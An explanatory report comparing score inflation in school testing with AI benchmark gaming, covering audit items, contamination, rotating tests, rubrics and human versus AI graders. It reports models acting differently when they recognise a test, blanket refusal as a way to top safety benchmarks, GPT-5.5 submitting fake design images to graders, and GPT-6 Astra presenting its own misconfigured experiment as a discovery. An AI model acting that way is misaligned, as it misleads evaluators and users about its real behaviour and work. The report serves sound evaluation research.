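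The size of conversation practice's advantage is uncertain because AI judges marked the conversations. The judges and the reward model are both meant to predict what people prefer, so conversation practice was closer to the test than mathematics practice was, and some of its gain could be score inflation. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower AlpacaEval scores but in the same order, with 21.9 for conversation practice and 8.9 for checkable mathematics. Conversation practice also kept a clear lead on Arena-Hard, 77.0 to 62.8, after the scores were adjusted for length and formatting.

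The experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and tested single replies rather than long tasks. Yin and colleagues also left out extended reasoning, where checkable rewards have helped most.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the reward model, which was already trained on a large collection of human preferences. Without a good way to judge replies, direct training may achieve much less. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. A developer who wants more tactful replies may therefore have to pay people to judge tact before training on it works better than relying on spillover from mathematics.

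## Second tests and unpredictable items as remedies

A developer who hopes that gains in mathematics will improve a model's advice first needs to know whether those gains are real. Schools have the same problem, and Ho and Polikoff conclude that researchers should generally check gains on state tests against a lower-stakes exam such as NAEP. A more ambitious version hides the second test inside the first.

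### The trouble with an outside test

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) lists several weaknesses of outside audit tests. NAEP covers only three grades and doesn't run every year. Schools may also excuse different pupils from each test. If these exclusions or pupils' effort change over time, the two sets of scores can diverge even without coaching.

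People also need to agree in advance on what result would discredit the first test. Soon after No Child Left Behind became law, the board that governs NAEP asked a panel how to use NAEP to check state results. The panel concluded that "any amount of growth" on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state's test, because differences in format and difficulty could explain a smaller gain. Under that rule, a NAEP gain of 0.01 standard deviations would confirm a gain of 0.4 on a state's test.

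Koretz and Béguin think the panel confused the state's test with what the test was meant to measure. If pupils can do fractions only when the question is multiple choice, they haven't learned fractions in the sense parents care about. A gain that disappears when the format changes is therefore evidence of inflation. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) makes a similar point about official standards. An employer near Washington may hire school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. For years each had its own mathematics standards, but the employer expected the same skills from everyone.

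### Hiding the audit inside the real test

Koretz and Béguin proposed putting the audit into the high-stakes test itself, which they call a self-monitoring assessment. Most questions stay as they were, but a few, the audit items, cover the same subject while avoiding the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. Pupils answer both kinds in one sitting and have the same reason to try on each. If they do much worse on the audit items than the difficulty of those items would explain, their scores are probably inflated. Audit items might also discourage narrow test preparation, but when Koretz reviewed the idea in 2015, nobody knew whether they did.

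One of his examples shows what an audit item has to change. New York tested its standard on using percentages, in contexts such as taxes and discounts, with 12 items in five years. Eleven of them gave the starting amount and the percentage, and pupils had to work out the result. An audit item could instead give the price of a jacket after a 25% discount, $60, and have pupils work out the original price. A pupil who has only practised taking a percentage of the number in the question will add 25% of $60 and answer $75 instead of the correct $80.

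Officials also have to decide when to introduce the audit items. If they introduce them in the first year, before coaching begins, they learn how hard the audit items are compared with the ordinary ones, which makes any later divergence in scores easy to interpret. But in the first year nobody knows which patterns the test will repeat, and introducing the audit items this early gives teachers time to prepare pupils for them too.

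Adding audit items later lets test writers target patterns that teachers are already exploiting, but it creates a statistical problem. Suppose a state repeats some questions each year so that it can compare one year's results with the next. Coaching raises the share of correct answers on those questions from 60% to 70%, although pupils have learned nothing, and the state concludes that its pupils have improved. If only 55% of them then answer a new audit item correctly, the state will assume that the item is hard, and the score inflation will go undetected.

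Koretz and Béguin describe five designs for dealing with this. One rotates several sets of audit items over the years. Another gives both kinds of item to pupils in a different state, who have no stake in the test, so that officials can see how hard the audit items are for pupils who haven't been coached. But schools in the other state would gain little from taking part, and their pupils might not try. In one field test the researchers knew of, most high school pupils left the difficult written questions blank.

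### The trials in New York

New York was a good place to try audit items because its officials already accepted that mathematics scores were inflated. The state's education commissioner and the chancellor of its Board of Regents had both said publicly that the results were misleading and had promised less predictable tests. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports three trials there, each covering three grades, to find out whether audit items could detect the known inflation.

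To write the items, the researchers sorted several years of past questions by standard and found many omissions and much repetition. Koretz mentions an algebra standard on angles that appeared six times in four years, while another on representing information in several ways never appeared. The researchers designed audit items for each stage at which the test narrowed its subject, which gave them four kinds. The examples in this table are illustrations, not items used in the trials.

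| Where the subject narrows | What the audit item tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state's standards leave something out | Content from NAEP or Massachusetts that New York's standards omit | A topic in geometry that only NAEP includes |
| The test skips some standards | A standard that never appears | Showing the same information in a table, an equation and a graph |
| A standard's wording is narrow | A closely related skill that the wording excludes | Finding a volume without being given the formula |
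| The questions take a predictable form | The same skill in a different form | Working back from a sale price to the original price |

The first kind is the most controversial, since teachers can fairly object to questions on material the state never asked them to teach. The researchers left it out of some test forms and flagged the results that included it.

In the first trial, random samples of pupils took a separate field test with six audit items in each form. The samples were small, and the pupils may not have tried hard. The second trial solved both problems by using the real state test, but the researchers could add at most four audit items to each form. The third trial became possible when New York lengthened its tests in 2011 and added questions on standards it had never tested before. The researchers treated those questions as audit items. That gave them about 200,000 pupils in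 each grade and more audit items per pupil, but the items were all of one kind out of the four, and the researchers hadn't chosen them.

Koretz and colleagues tested whether the gap between scores on ordinary and audit items was larger where teachers had most reason to coach, because a gap alone might only mean that the audit items were harder. Suppose two groups of pupils both answer 65% of the ordinary items correctly. The first group, who scored well above the pass mark the year before, get 55% of the audit items right, while the second group, who had just missed the pass mark, get 51%. Harder audit items could explain the first group's 10-point gap, but they don't readily explain why the second group's gap is four points larger.

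In many of the comparisons, the gap was larger for pupils who had just missed the pass mark and in schools with more poverty, as the researchers had expected from earlier research on test preparation. Some comparisons showed no such difference. In the trial that used newly tested standards, the audit worked in two of the three grades. These results are more encouraging than they sound, because the method can't detect inflation that all pupils share equally, and several other features of the trials made inflation harder to find.

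The failures suggest that it isn't enough for an item to be new. Pupils may still be able to answer a question on a previously untested standard with a method they practised for something else. An audit item has to break the particular pattern that teachers are using and test something that pupils ought to know. The form of a question can also matter. Koretz and Béguin report that in research on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, items that closely copied both the content and the style of an earlier question were generally easier than items that shared only its mathematics.

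### Why the method hardly spread

Koretz was responsible for all four pilot trials of self-monitoring assessments that had taken place by 2015. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011) lists a five-year federal grant of $1,564,713 to Harvard for developing the idea. But few of the people in charge of testing had a reason to want such assessments. Everyone from classroom teachers to state superintendents benefited when scores rose, and nobody's job depended on finding out how they had risen. Officials in at least three states refused to give Koretz data and told him they feared unwelcome findings.

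Unpredictable tests also cost more, because writing a new question takes longer than adapting an old one. They can be unpopular too. Koretz took part in discussions where state officials worried that teachers and parents would protest. Their concern was reasonable, because unexpected questions are hard to justify to a pupil whose diploma depends on the test.

Test makers also have a good technical reason to keep questions closely alike from year to year: a change in scores is then less likely to come from an accidental change in difficulty. Testing companies have put considerable effort into templates that produce nearly interchangeable questions. In the economist George Baker's terms, this reduces noise but can increase distortion, because teachers can learn the template. Koretz complains that his profession has studied the effect on noise for decades but paid little attention to the effect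 on distortion.

### New versions of an old AI benchmark

AI researchers have built audit tests as well. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and by 2024 the best models were solving more than 90% of its test questions. Researchers at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, then had people write GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems of the same type and difficulty. Some models scored up to 13 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, though the researchers revised this figure to 8 points in a later version of their paper. The leading models of the time scored only slightly lower on GSM1k or no lower at all.

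The result is reassuring about leaks in the leading models, but it is weaker evidence about coaching. GSM1k was written to match the style of GSM8K, so it could expose a model that had memorized answers, but not one whose developer had trained it heavily on that style of problem. The 1991 district study similarly found almost no score inflation when it used new questions in the familiar format, but a good deal when it used tests that looked different.

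Later in 2024, researchers at Apple changed the problems more freely in a test called GSM-Symbolic. Scores fell somewhat when only the numbers changed, and much further when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. These altered problems are closer to New York's audit items. The larger drop still doesn't prove that the original scores were inflated, because an irrelevant sentence makes a problem harder for people too. The models in the study are also now more than two years old.

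IFBench serves as a content audit of IFEval because it tests types of instruction that IFEval doesn't include. As in New York, though, the audit items may simply be harder.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model solves 425 of 500 old problems and 400 of 500 new ones that match them in difficulty. Its scores are 85% and 80%, so the estimated inflation is 5 points. If the two sets are independent samples, the usual 95% margin of error is:

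1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 0.047

The estimate is therefore 5 points, give or take 4.7. The real inflation could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10 points, so even 1,000 problems are too few to show whether a gap of this size is serious.

Pairing the problems helps. Koretz and Béguin note that an audit is more powerful if each audit item corresponds to a particular ordinary item, because a hard topic then affects both members of the pair. The same scores might break down like this:

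| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 380 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 55 |

Only the 65 pairs with different results now contribute to the gap. The gap is still (45 − 20)/500, or 5 points, but the margin of error falls to about 3.1 points, so it is implausible that there is no inflation.

The calculation assumes that the new problems are as hard as the old ones. An evaluator can check this with a model whose training ended before the old problems were published. If that model scores 60% on the old set and 57% on the new one, difficulty may account for 3 of the 5 points. The model serves the same purpose as Koretz and Béguin's pupils in another state, without the risk that bored pupils will leave hard questions blank. However, such models are often old and weak, so they are of little use for comparing the difficulty of problems that only recent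 models can solve.

### Dated, private and rotating tests

Another way to avoid leaked questions is to use only those that appeared after a model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench, released in 2024, does this by recording when each of its programming problems first appeared in a contest. LiveCodeBench found that one of DeepSeek's models did markedly worse on problems published after roughly the date its training data ended. Dates can mislead if a contest reuses an old idea or a developer doesn't disclose when training stopped.

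A benchmark's owner can also keep the questions private. This works only if the owner is independent of the model's developer and can run the model without showing the developer the questions, which is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, caused a dispute in early 2025 because OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to about 50 problems. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that it hadn't.

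Rotating tests replace some of their questions at regular intervals. LiveBench, another benchmark from 2024, planned to replace all of its questions about every six months. When scores rise on a rotating school test, it is hard to tell whether pupils have improved or the new questions are easier. AI evaluators have a much better way to find out, because they can give the new questions to last year's model if it is still available. A state can't give its 2026 test to fourth-graders as they were in 2019.

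### What favours AI and what counts against it

Models are easier to retest than students. A developer can give a model thousands of audit items without taking time from lessons, whereas Koretz and colleagues had to fit theirs into four places on a test form. Running each problem many times averages out the luck in a model's answers, though it can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of problems. Evaluators also control exactly what the model sees, so they can change one detail of a question and keep everything else the same. Unpredictable questions won't draw protests from parents, as they might in schools. Developers may object, but they can't easily argue that their customers will ask only familiar questions.

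The economist Eric Hanushek suggested that schools write a very large bank of questions, publish all of it and give each pupil a random selection. If the bank covered the whole subject, teachers could teach to the test without doing any harm. The proposal is attractive for schools, but it depends on children being unable to memorize thousands of answers. It would not work for AI, where leaked questions are a lasting problem, because models can memorize that many.

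New questions for AI also tend to become more expensive over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models the value of a benchmark question as the product of two numbers. The first is highest when the question is about as hard as the best models can manage, and falls if the question is much easier or harder. The second is 1 minus the question's exposure through leaks or targeted training. A question of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.8 therefore keeps only a fifth of its value. An easy question that every leading model can answer has almost no value for comparing them, even if it has been kept completely secret.

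Schools mainly have to deal with exposure, because next year's fourth-graders will be about as able as this year's and questions of the same difficulty will still work. Benchmark owners have to replace leaked questions and also make the new ones harder. Esposito and Zhang note that systems outscored people on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within 18 months of its release. Harder questions need better experts, and the model assumes, plausibly, that their cost rises at an increasing rate with difficulty.

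Esposito and Zhang's argument about who will pay is more convincing. Suppose a new set of expert-written questions costs $1 million and is worth $3 million to everyone who relies on AI scores. If its maker can collect only 20% of that value, it will earn $600,000 and lose $400,000, so a private company has no reason to make it. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding for protected pools of questions, with independent owners who publish how they write and mark the questions but not the questions themselves. This would also address part of the problem Koretz met in the states, because the auditor wouldn't depend on the organisation whose scores it was checking.

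Replacing only the questions that are easy to rewrite would not be enough. A program can produce any number of new versions of a word problem by changing its names and numbers, but these versions mainly help detect memorization. Detecting coaching requires working out which patterns a developer's training has exploited, and outsiders rarely know what the training contained.

### When a model recognizes a test

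If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the test may not show how it ordinarily behaves, such as whether it cheats when nobody seems to be checking. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, meaning it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use 83% of the time. Chance would give 0.5, and people in the same study scored 0.92.

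New scenarios don't correct for a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model behaves honestly in 98% of the old scenarios because it recognizes them as tests, but in only 80% of real tasks. If it also recognizes the new scenarios as tests, it will again score about 98%. The old and new scores will match, so the audit will appear to confirm a score that is 18 percentage points too high. Audit scenarios for behaviour therefore need to resemble real use closely, which is harder than making them new.

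### What neither test measures

An audit can also miss a quality because neither test measures it. If the old test checks whether a reply to an upset customer has fewer than 100 words, and a perfectly matched new test checks for fewer than 120, a model may do equally well on both. The evaluator can trust that the model keeps to word limits, but still knows nothing about its tact. In schools, a second mathematics test can show that scores on the first were inflated, but it can't show what pupils lost when their school cut history.

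Researchers can sometimes learn more by looking at what happens to people later. Ho and Polikoff describe a study by Deming and colleagues, who followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. In schools at risk of an official "low performing" label, pupils' test scores rose, more of them started and finished university, and they earned more at age 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which Deming and colleagues attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test. Earnings can reflect abilities that no exam covers, but the researchers had to wait until the pupils were 25, whereas developers often replace an AI model within a year.

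## Broader coverage and expert judgement as remedies

Anyone who wants to know how much history pupils have learned, or whether a chatbot is tactful, has to assess it directly. School systems have tried to do this by testing more subjects, using measures other than test scores, and asking experts to judge pupils' work.

### Planning a test from the domain

A test blueprint sets out what a test should cover before anyone writes a question. Its authors list the parts of the domain, give each part a share of the marks to match its importance, and work out how many questions each part needs. A blueprint for testing a customer support chatbot might look like this, with invented weights:

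| Part of the job | Share of marks | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right facts about the account | 25% | A program compares them with the records |
| Solving the technical problem | 35% | A program checks that the service works again |
| Explaining the solution clearly | 20% | A customer tries to follow the explanation |
| Treating an upset customer tactfully | 20% | A person reads the conversation |

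A developer with no budget for human markers can still test the first two parts, which carry 60% of the marks. But the two empty rows in the blueprint make it hard to present this partial result as a score for the whole job.

Developers of AI benchmarks often start with the questions they can get. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 12.3% took all their tasks from sources that happened to be available, and another 27.0% took some of them this way. This can leave gaps in what a benchmark tests. Contestants in AIME, an American mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made of AIME problems won't show whether a model can handle awkward numbers, much as a test full of 3:4:5 triangles won't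 show whether pupils understand the Pythagorean theorem.

A blueprint also requires some agreement about what the domain is. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness, which have several possible meanings or no clear one. In 81.3% of benchmarks, a program compared at least some answers with a fixed correct answer, while only 13.0% used any human ratings. Only 16.0% of papers gave statistical tests or margins of error, so readers of the others had little way to tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

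The review itself relied on judgement. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review's exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

### More indicators in American schools

The simplest way to protect a neglected subject is to test it too. From the 2007–08 school year, No Child Left Behind required states to test science, though it set no targets for the results. But each new test takes time away from lessons. Some subjects will always be untested, and if science scores start to count, schools have one more reason to cut an untested subject such as music.

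In 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, in an attempt to judge schools on more than test scores. States still had to test reading and mathematics every year, but they also had to rate schools on at least one indicator of "school quality or student success". They could choose almost anything, including pupils' engagement or school atmosphere, as long as the indicator was valid, reliable, comparable across the state and available separately for each group of pupils.

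Congress had invited states to measure what tests miss, and about three-quarters of them chose chronic absence, which usually means missing at least 10% of school days. Schools already kept attendance registers, so this measure cost almost nothing and easily met the law's conditions. Many states also counted how many pupils took advanced courses or earned job qualifications. Only a few used pupil surveys, which come closer to measuring whether a school is a good place to learn.

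Absence is still worth measuring, since pupils who miss a lot of school tend to fall behind. But the chronic absence rate has the same weakness as a pass mark. In a school year of 180 days, a pupil counts as chronically absent after missing 18 days but not 17. A school that wants a better rate therefore has an incentive to concentrate on pupils near that threshold, because helping a child who has already missed 40 days can't improve the rate.

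Schools can also corrupt indicators other than test scores. The public school district in Washington, DC had won national praise for its rising high school graduation rate. In 2018 an official review found that about a third of the previous year's graduates had received diplomas in breach of the rules, many after missing too many classes.

A new indicator may also affect schools' ratings less than its official weight suggests. Suppose a state gives test scores a weight of 90% and a pupil survey 10%. If schools' test results range from 40 to 90 but nearly all their survey results lie between 70 and 80, test scores can change a school's total by 45 points, while a poor survey result will usually lower it by no more than one.

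Keeping the measures separate avoids this. California, for example, gives each school a colour for each indicator, so parents can see that a school is strong in mathematics and weak on attendance. However, federal law requires every state to identify its lowest-performing schools for extra help, so California still needs a rule for combining the colours, and schools can work out which indicators count most.

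### When separate measures aren't separate

AI developers can publish many scores side by side much more easily than schools can, because running another benchmark takes no lesson time. But it is hard to know whether the scores measure different things. To investigate this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in roughly the same order, and a test of something else should rank them differently.

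Benchmarks of abilities failed to distinguish one ability from another. Those labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" ranked models about as similarly to each other as to benchmarks with their own label, so publishing both adds less information than it seems to. Safety benchmarks often disagreed with others that had the same label. Several tests of bias differed on which models were best, as did several tests of refusing dangerous requests. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because "bias" may refer to several different things.

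BBQ, a popular bias test, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new model, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when its model has only become better at reasoning.

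An additional measure is most useful when it detects the easiest way of cheating on the first. A model can get a perfect score for refusing dangerous requests by refusing everything. Researchers therefore wrote tests of over-refusal, which contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other. A developer who has to publish both scores can't raise both just by making the model more cautious.

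### Benchmarks made from real jobs

Several recent benchmarks base their tasks on the work people do in their jobs rather than on what is easy to mark. They differ in how they decide which work to include.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) selects occupations by their economic importance. It draws on the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it covers the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks from their own work, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

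Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from the kinds of work clients pay for. They bought 240 finished projects, including animations, architectural plans and product designs, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers said which of their duties they would like to hand over to AI. Reporters, for instance, particularly wanted help checking facts against source documents.

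| Benchmark | What the score means | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Share of comparisons in which the AI's work was at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% in October 2025, above 70% by May 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects that a reasonable client would accept and that matched the freelancer's work | 2.5% in October 2025, 15.8% in mid-2026 |
| JobBench | Weighted share of marking criteria met | 45.9% in May 2026 |

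The latest Remote Labor Index figure, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is for Claude Fable 5, which newer models have since replaced. Part of the rise came from better scaffolding, the software around the model. According to 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, a second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

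These benchmarks cover far more of the economy than a coding test, but each also leaves out work that is hard to assess. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also rejected projects that required contact with other people, and their final projects cover 23 categories. GDPval leaves out work that requires communication between people or depends on unwritten knowledge. Li and colleagues kept only duties that they could evaluate, and then kept a task only if AI agents, across all their attempts combined, had met more than 90% of its criteria. This helps remove impossible tasks, but it also removes tasks that no current agent can do.

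The work they leave out overlaps with what Wang and colleagues found missing from earlier agent benchmarks, especially dealing with other people. A blueprint that started from the whole domain would at least have listed that work.

There is also no neutral way to choose which fields a benchmark covers. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that choosing work by its share of the economy is a mistake, and that a benchmark should cover the fields where advanced AI will matter most. They include chip design and cybersecurity and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark. How close AI seems to being ready to do people's jobs therefore depends a good deal on which jobs the evaluator includes.

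### Paying teachers by a manager's judgement

An evaluation that covers more of the domain will eventually include work that no program can mark, so people must judge it. Those judges may be biased or careless. A trial in Pakistan compared judgement directly with test scores.

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, worked for 18 months with 234 schools belonging to a private chain and randomly gave each school one of three ways of setting teachers' pay rises:

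| Scheme | How the school set the rise |
|---|---|
| Flat | Every teacher received 5% |
| Manager's rating | 0–10%, depending on how the head or deputy head ranked the teacher against colleagues |
| Test scores | 0–10%, depending on how much the teacher's pupils improved compared with others who had started at the same level |

Both performance schemes ranked teachers within their own school and used the same scale of pay rises, so they differed mainly in who or what did the ranking. Managers could reward whatever they liked, but they had to give each teacher between four and ten criteria in advance. The criteria included improving pupils' spoken English and helping to plan after-school events.

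The researchers tested the pupils at the end of the year. Compared with flat pay, pay based on managers' ratings raised scores by 0.086 standard deviations, about as much as the 0.092 gain from test-based pay. Either gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The two schemes differed in their other effects. In 6,800 hours of filmed lessons, teachers in schools with flat pay spent about 8 seconds of each 20-minute observation on test preparation. Those with test-based pay spent about 46 seconds, which was still less than 4% of the time. They also raised their voices more and involved pupils less. Teachers whose managers rated them showed no such decline, and they came to work six more days in the year.

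Pupils whose teachers were paid by test scores were more likely to want to change schools than those whose teachers were paid by managers' ratings, and the evidence for this is strong. They also reported less love of learning, but that difference is only weakly significant. On the overall measure of pupils' social and emotional development, neither scheme differed clearly from flat pay. A summary by the research network J-PAL, *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, adds that the changes in teaching occurred mainly among teachers who hadn't wanted performance pay.

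The researchers measured learning with the same final test that determined pay in the test-based schools, so some of the gain there could be score inflation. But pupils gained about as much on questions from international exams and from earlier years' work, which teachers had little reason to practise. Inflation is even less likely in the schools where managers set pay, because no teacher's pay rise there depended directly on the test.

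Judgement worked so well partly because managers visited each teacher's lessons between four and five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do. They also cared about learning. When Andrabi and Brown asked them to rate imaginary teachers, they gave pupils' progress about twice as much weight as attendance or classroom discipline, and they didn't rate teachers with female names lower. Real teachers rarely complained of favouritism, and felt they had more control over a manager's rating than over their pupils' scores.

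Some managers were poor judges, and in the fifth of schools where teachers considered their manager's ratings least accurate, paying by those ratings had no clear effect on learning. A manager's judgement can also become as narrow as a test if it focuses on test results. Among the schools where ratings determined pay, those whose managers had focused more on test results when setting teachers' goals before the trial had higher test scores and worse social and emotional development among students.

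The pupils came from well-off families and the scheme lasted one year. Over a longer period, teachers might learn to please their managers instead of teaching better. Only about a sixth of the schools used test-based pay, so its effects are less certain than those of managers' ratings.

### Vermont's portfolios

A manager in Pakistan only had to compare colleagues in one building. Judgement is harder to use when thousands of people have to apply the same standard.

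In the early 1990s Vermont tried to assess writing and mathematics using portfolios of work that fourth- and eighth-graders had done during the year. Teachers marked the work against several criteria on a four-point scale. The state hoped to encourage better teaching and to produce scores for comparing schools.

RAND researchers led by Koretz found that the programme affected teaching. Many teachers spent more time on problem solving and mathematical writing, and principals tended to find the portfolios burdensome but worthwhile. The scores were much less successful. In the first full year, the typical correlation between two teachers' marks for the same work on the same criterion was only about 0.4. The state dropped most of its plans to publish comparisons.

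More markers would have made the scores more reliable. If two markers' scores have a correlation of 0.4 and their errors are independent, the average of six markers' scores has a reliability of (6 × 0.4)/(1 + 5 × 0.4), or 0.8. That is respectable for an exam, but it requires six markers to read every portfolio.

Agreement between markers in mathematics improved considerably in the second year, after the state revised its methods and trained teachers better, but agreement in writing improved much less. Part of the problem was that teachers had set different tasks and given pupils different amounts of help, so even a perfect marker couldn't have said which pupil was the better writer.

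AI evaluators can avoid that problem by giving every model the same tasks and the same help. They still have to find good markers.

### Who should mark an AI system's work

Professionals are the most convincing judges, but they are also the most expensive. For GDPval, they compared an AI system's work with another professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so evaluating one model required nearly 2,000 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work. The comparisons weren't completely blind, because some models have a recognizable style and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its output.

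Two professionals making the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to do the comparisons, and its choices agreed with the professionals' 66% of the time. These agreement rates understate the difference in accuracy between the model and a professional. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and graders make mistakes independently. Two professionals who are each right 82% of the time will then agree 71% of the time, and a model that agrees with them 66% of the time is right only about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three professionals would be right about 92% of the time. Running the same model three times would help much less because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

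High agreement between graders can also be misleading. Mazeika and colleagues report that human graders of the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time on whether work was acceptable. But when the benchmark appeared, even the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects. Two graders who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The graders were surely not guessing, but the figure doesn't show that they would agree on borderline work, which is becoming more common as the models improve.

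The Center for AI Safety later tested whether AI models could replace these graders. According to 凤凰网, AI graders put the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. The researchers had adjusted the graders to give accurate results for older models, but the adjustment failed for new ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a three-dimensional design. A grader could discover this only by opening the design itself, which requires some of the skills needed to do the work.

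AI judges also affect what a benchmark measures. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if both used an AI judge than if both were presented as measuring the same thing. This may be partly because such benchmarks use open-ended questions. But AI judges are also known to favour long answers and answers like their own, and a model whose answers fit a judge's preferences will do well on every benchmark that uses that judge.

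Public votes are cheaper still. In a 2024 study by Chatbot Arena's founders, users' votes matched experts' choices 72–83% of the time. But voters rarely check facts, and they tend to like long, attractively formatted replies. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which took second place. The version Meta released ranked far lower. Votes are good evidence of what people enjoy reading, which is part of a chatbot's purpose, but they don't reliably show whether its tax advice is correct.

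### How a rubric can become a checklist

A rubric is a written marking scheme. It can make judgement cheaper and more consistent by breaking a broad question, such as whether a report is good, into smaller ones that less expert markers or AI models can answer. JobBench has about 36 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. Marking a full run costs about $2 or less with a cheap AI judge and around $40 with a stronger one. Li and colleagues found that the two judges gave almost the same scores. However, two AI judges can make the same mistakes, so a comparison with human professionals would have been more convincing.

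A rubric for replies to upset customers might start with a single criterion, that the reply is tactful. If markers disagree about what counts as tactful, the rubric's designers might replace that criterion with four that everyone can recognize. The reply must apologize, name the customer's problem, offer a next step and contain no technical terms. Markers would then agree almost perfectly, but a chatbot could pass with a tactless reply such as "Sorry your heating has been off for a week. Next step: read page 12 of the manual." The revision has replaced a judgement of tact with something very like IFEval's list of checkable instructions.

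JobBench shows the same pressure. Li and colleagues required each criterion to refer to something verifiable and to be clear enough that two graders couldn't reasonably disagree about its meaning. These rules are sensible for getting consistent marks, but they exclude most of what people mean by tact, style or good judgement.

The Remote Labor Index tried detailed rubrics but abandoned them because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Graders instead look at the whole piece of work, decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, and explain their decision in writing.

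Adding up rubric items creates another problem, because work can meet most of them and still be unusable. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but that a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important discovery about those models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models didn't meet the standard either.

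An agent can have a high average score and still produce a lot of unusable work. If a task has 36 essential requirements and the agent meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 36 only 48% of the time. JobBench partly allows for this by grouping related criteria and giving no credit for a group unless the agent meets every criterion in it.

A rubric does less damage when it supports a marker's judgement without replacing it. Markers can use the rubric's items to explain their decisions but may still fail a reply that meets all of them. Markers will agree less often, since they will use this discretion differently, but they will be able to penalize the reply about page 12.

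### Making expert time go further

Experts can't mark everything an AI developer needs marked. Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 tasks with eight attempts at each. At an hour per attempt, marking a single round of training would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's full-time work. Training therefore has to use a substitute that takes less expert time, such as a rubric or an AI grader, and the model will learn to satisfy that substitute. Expert judgement is more practical for checking the finished model.

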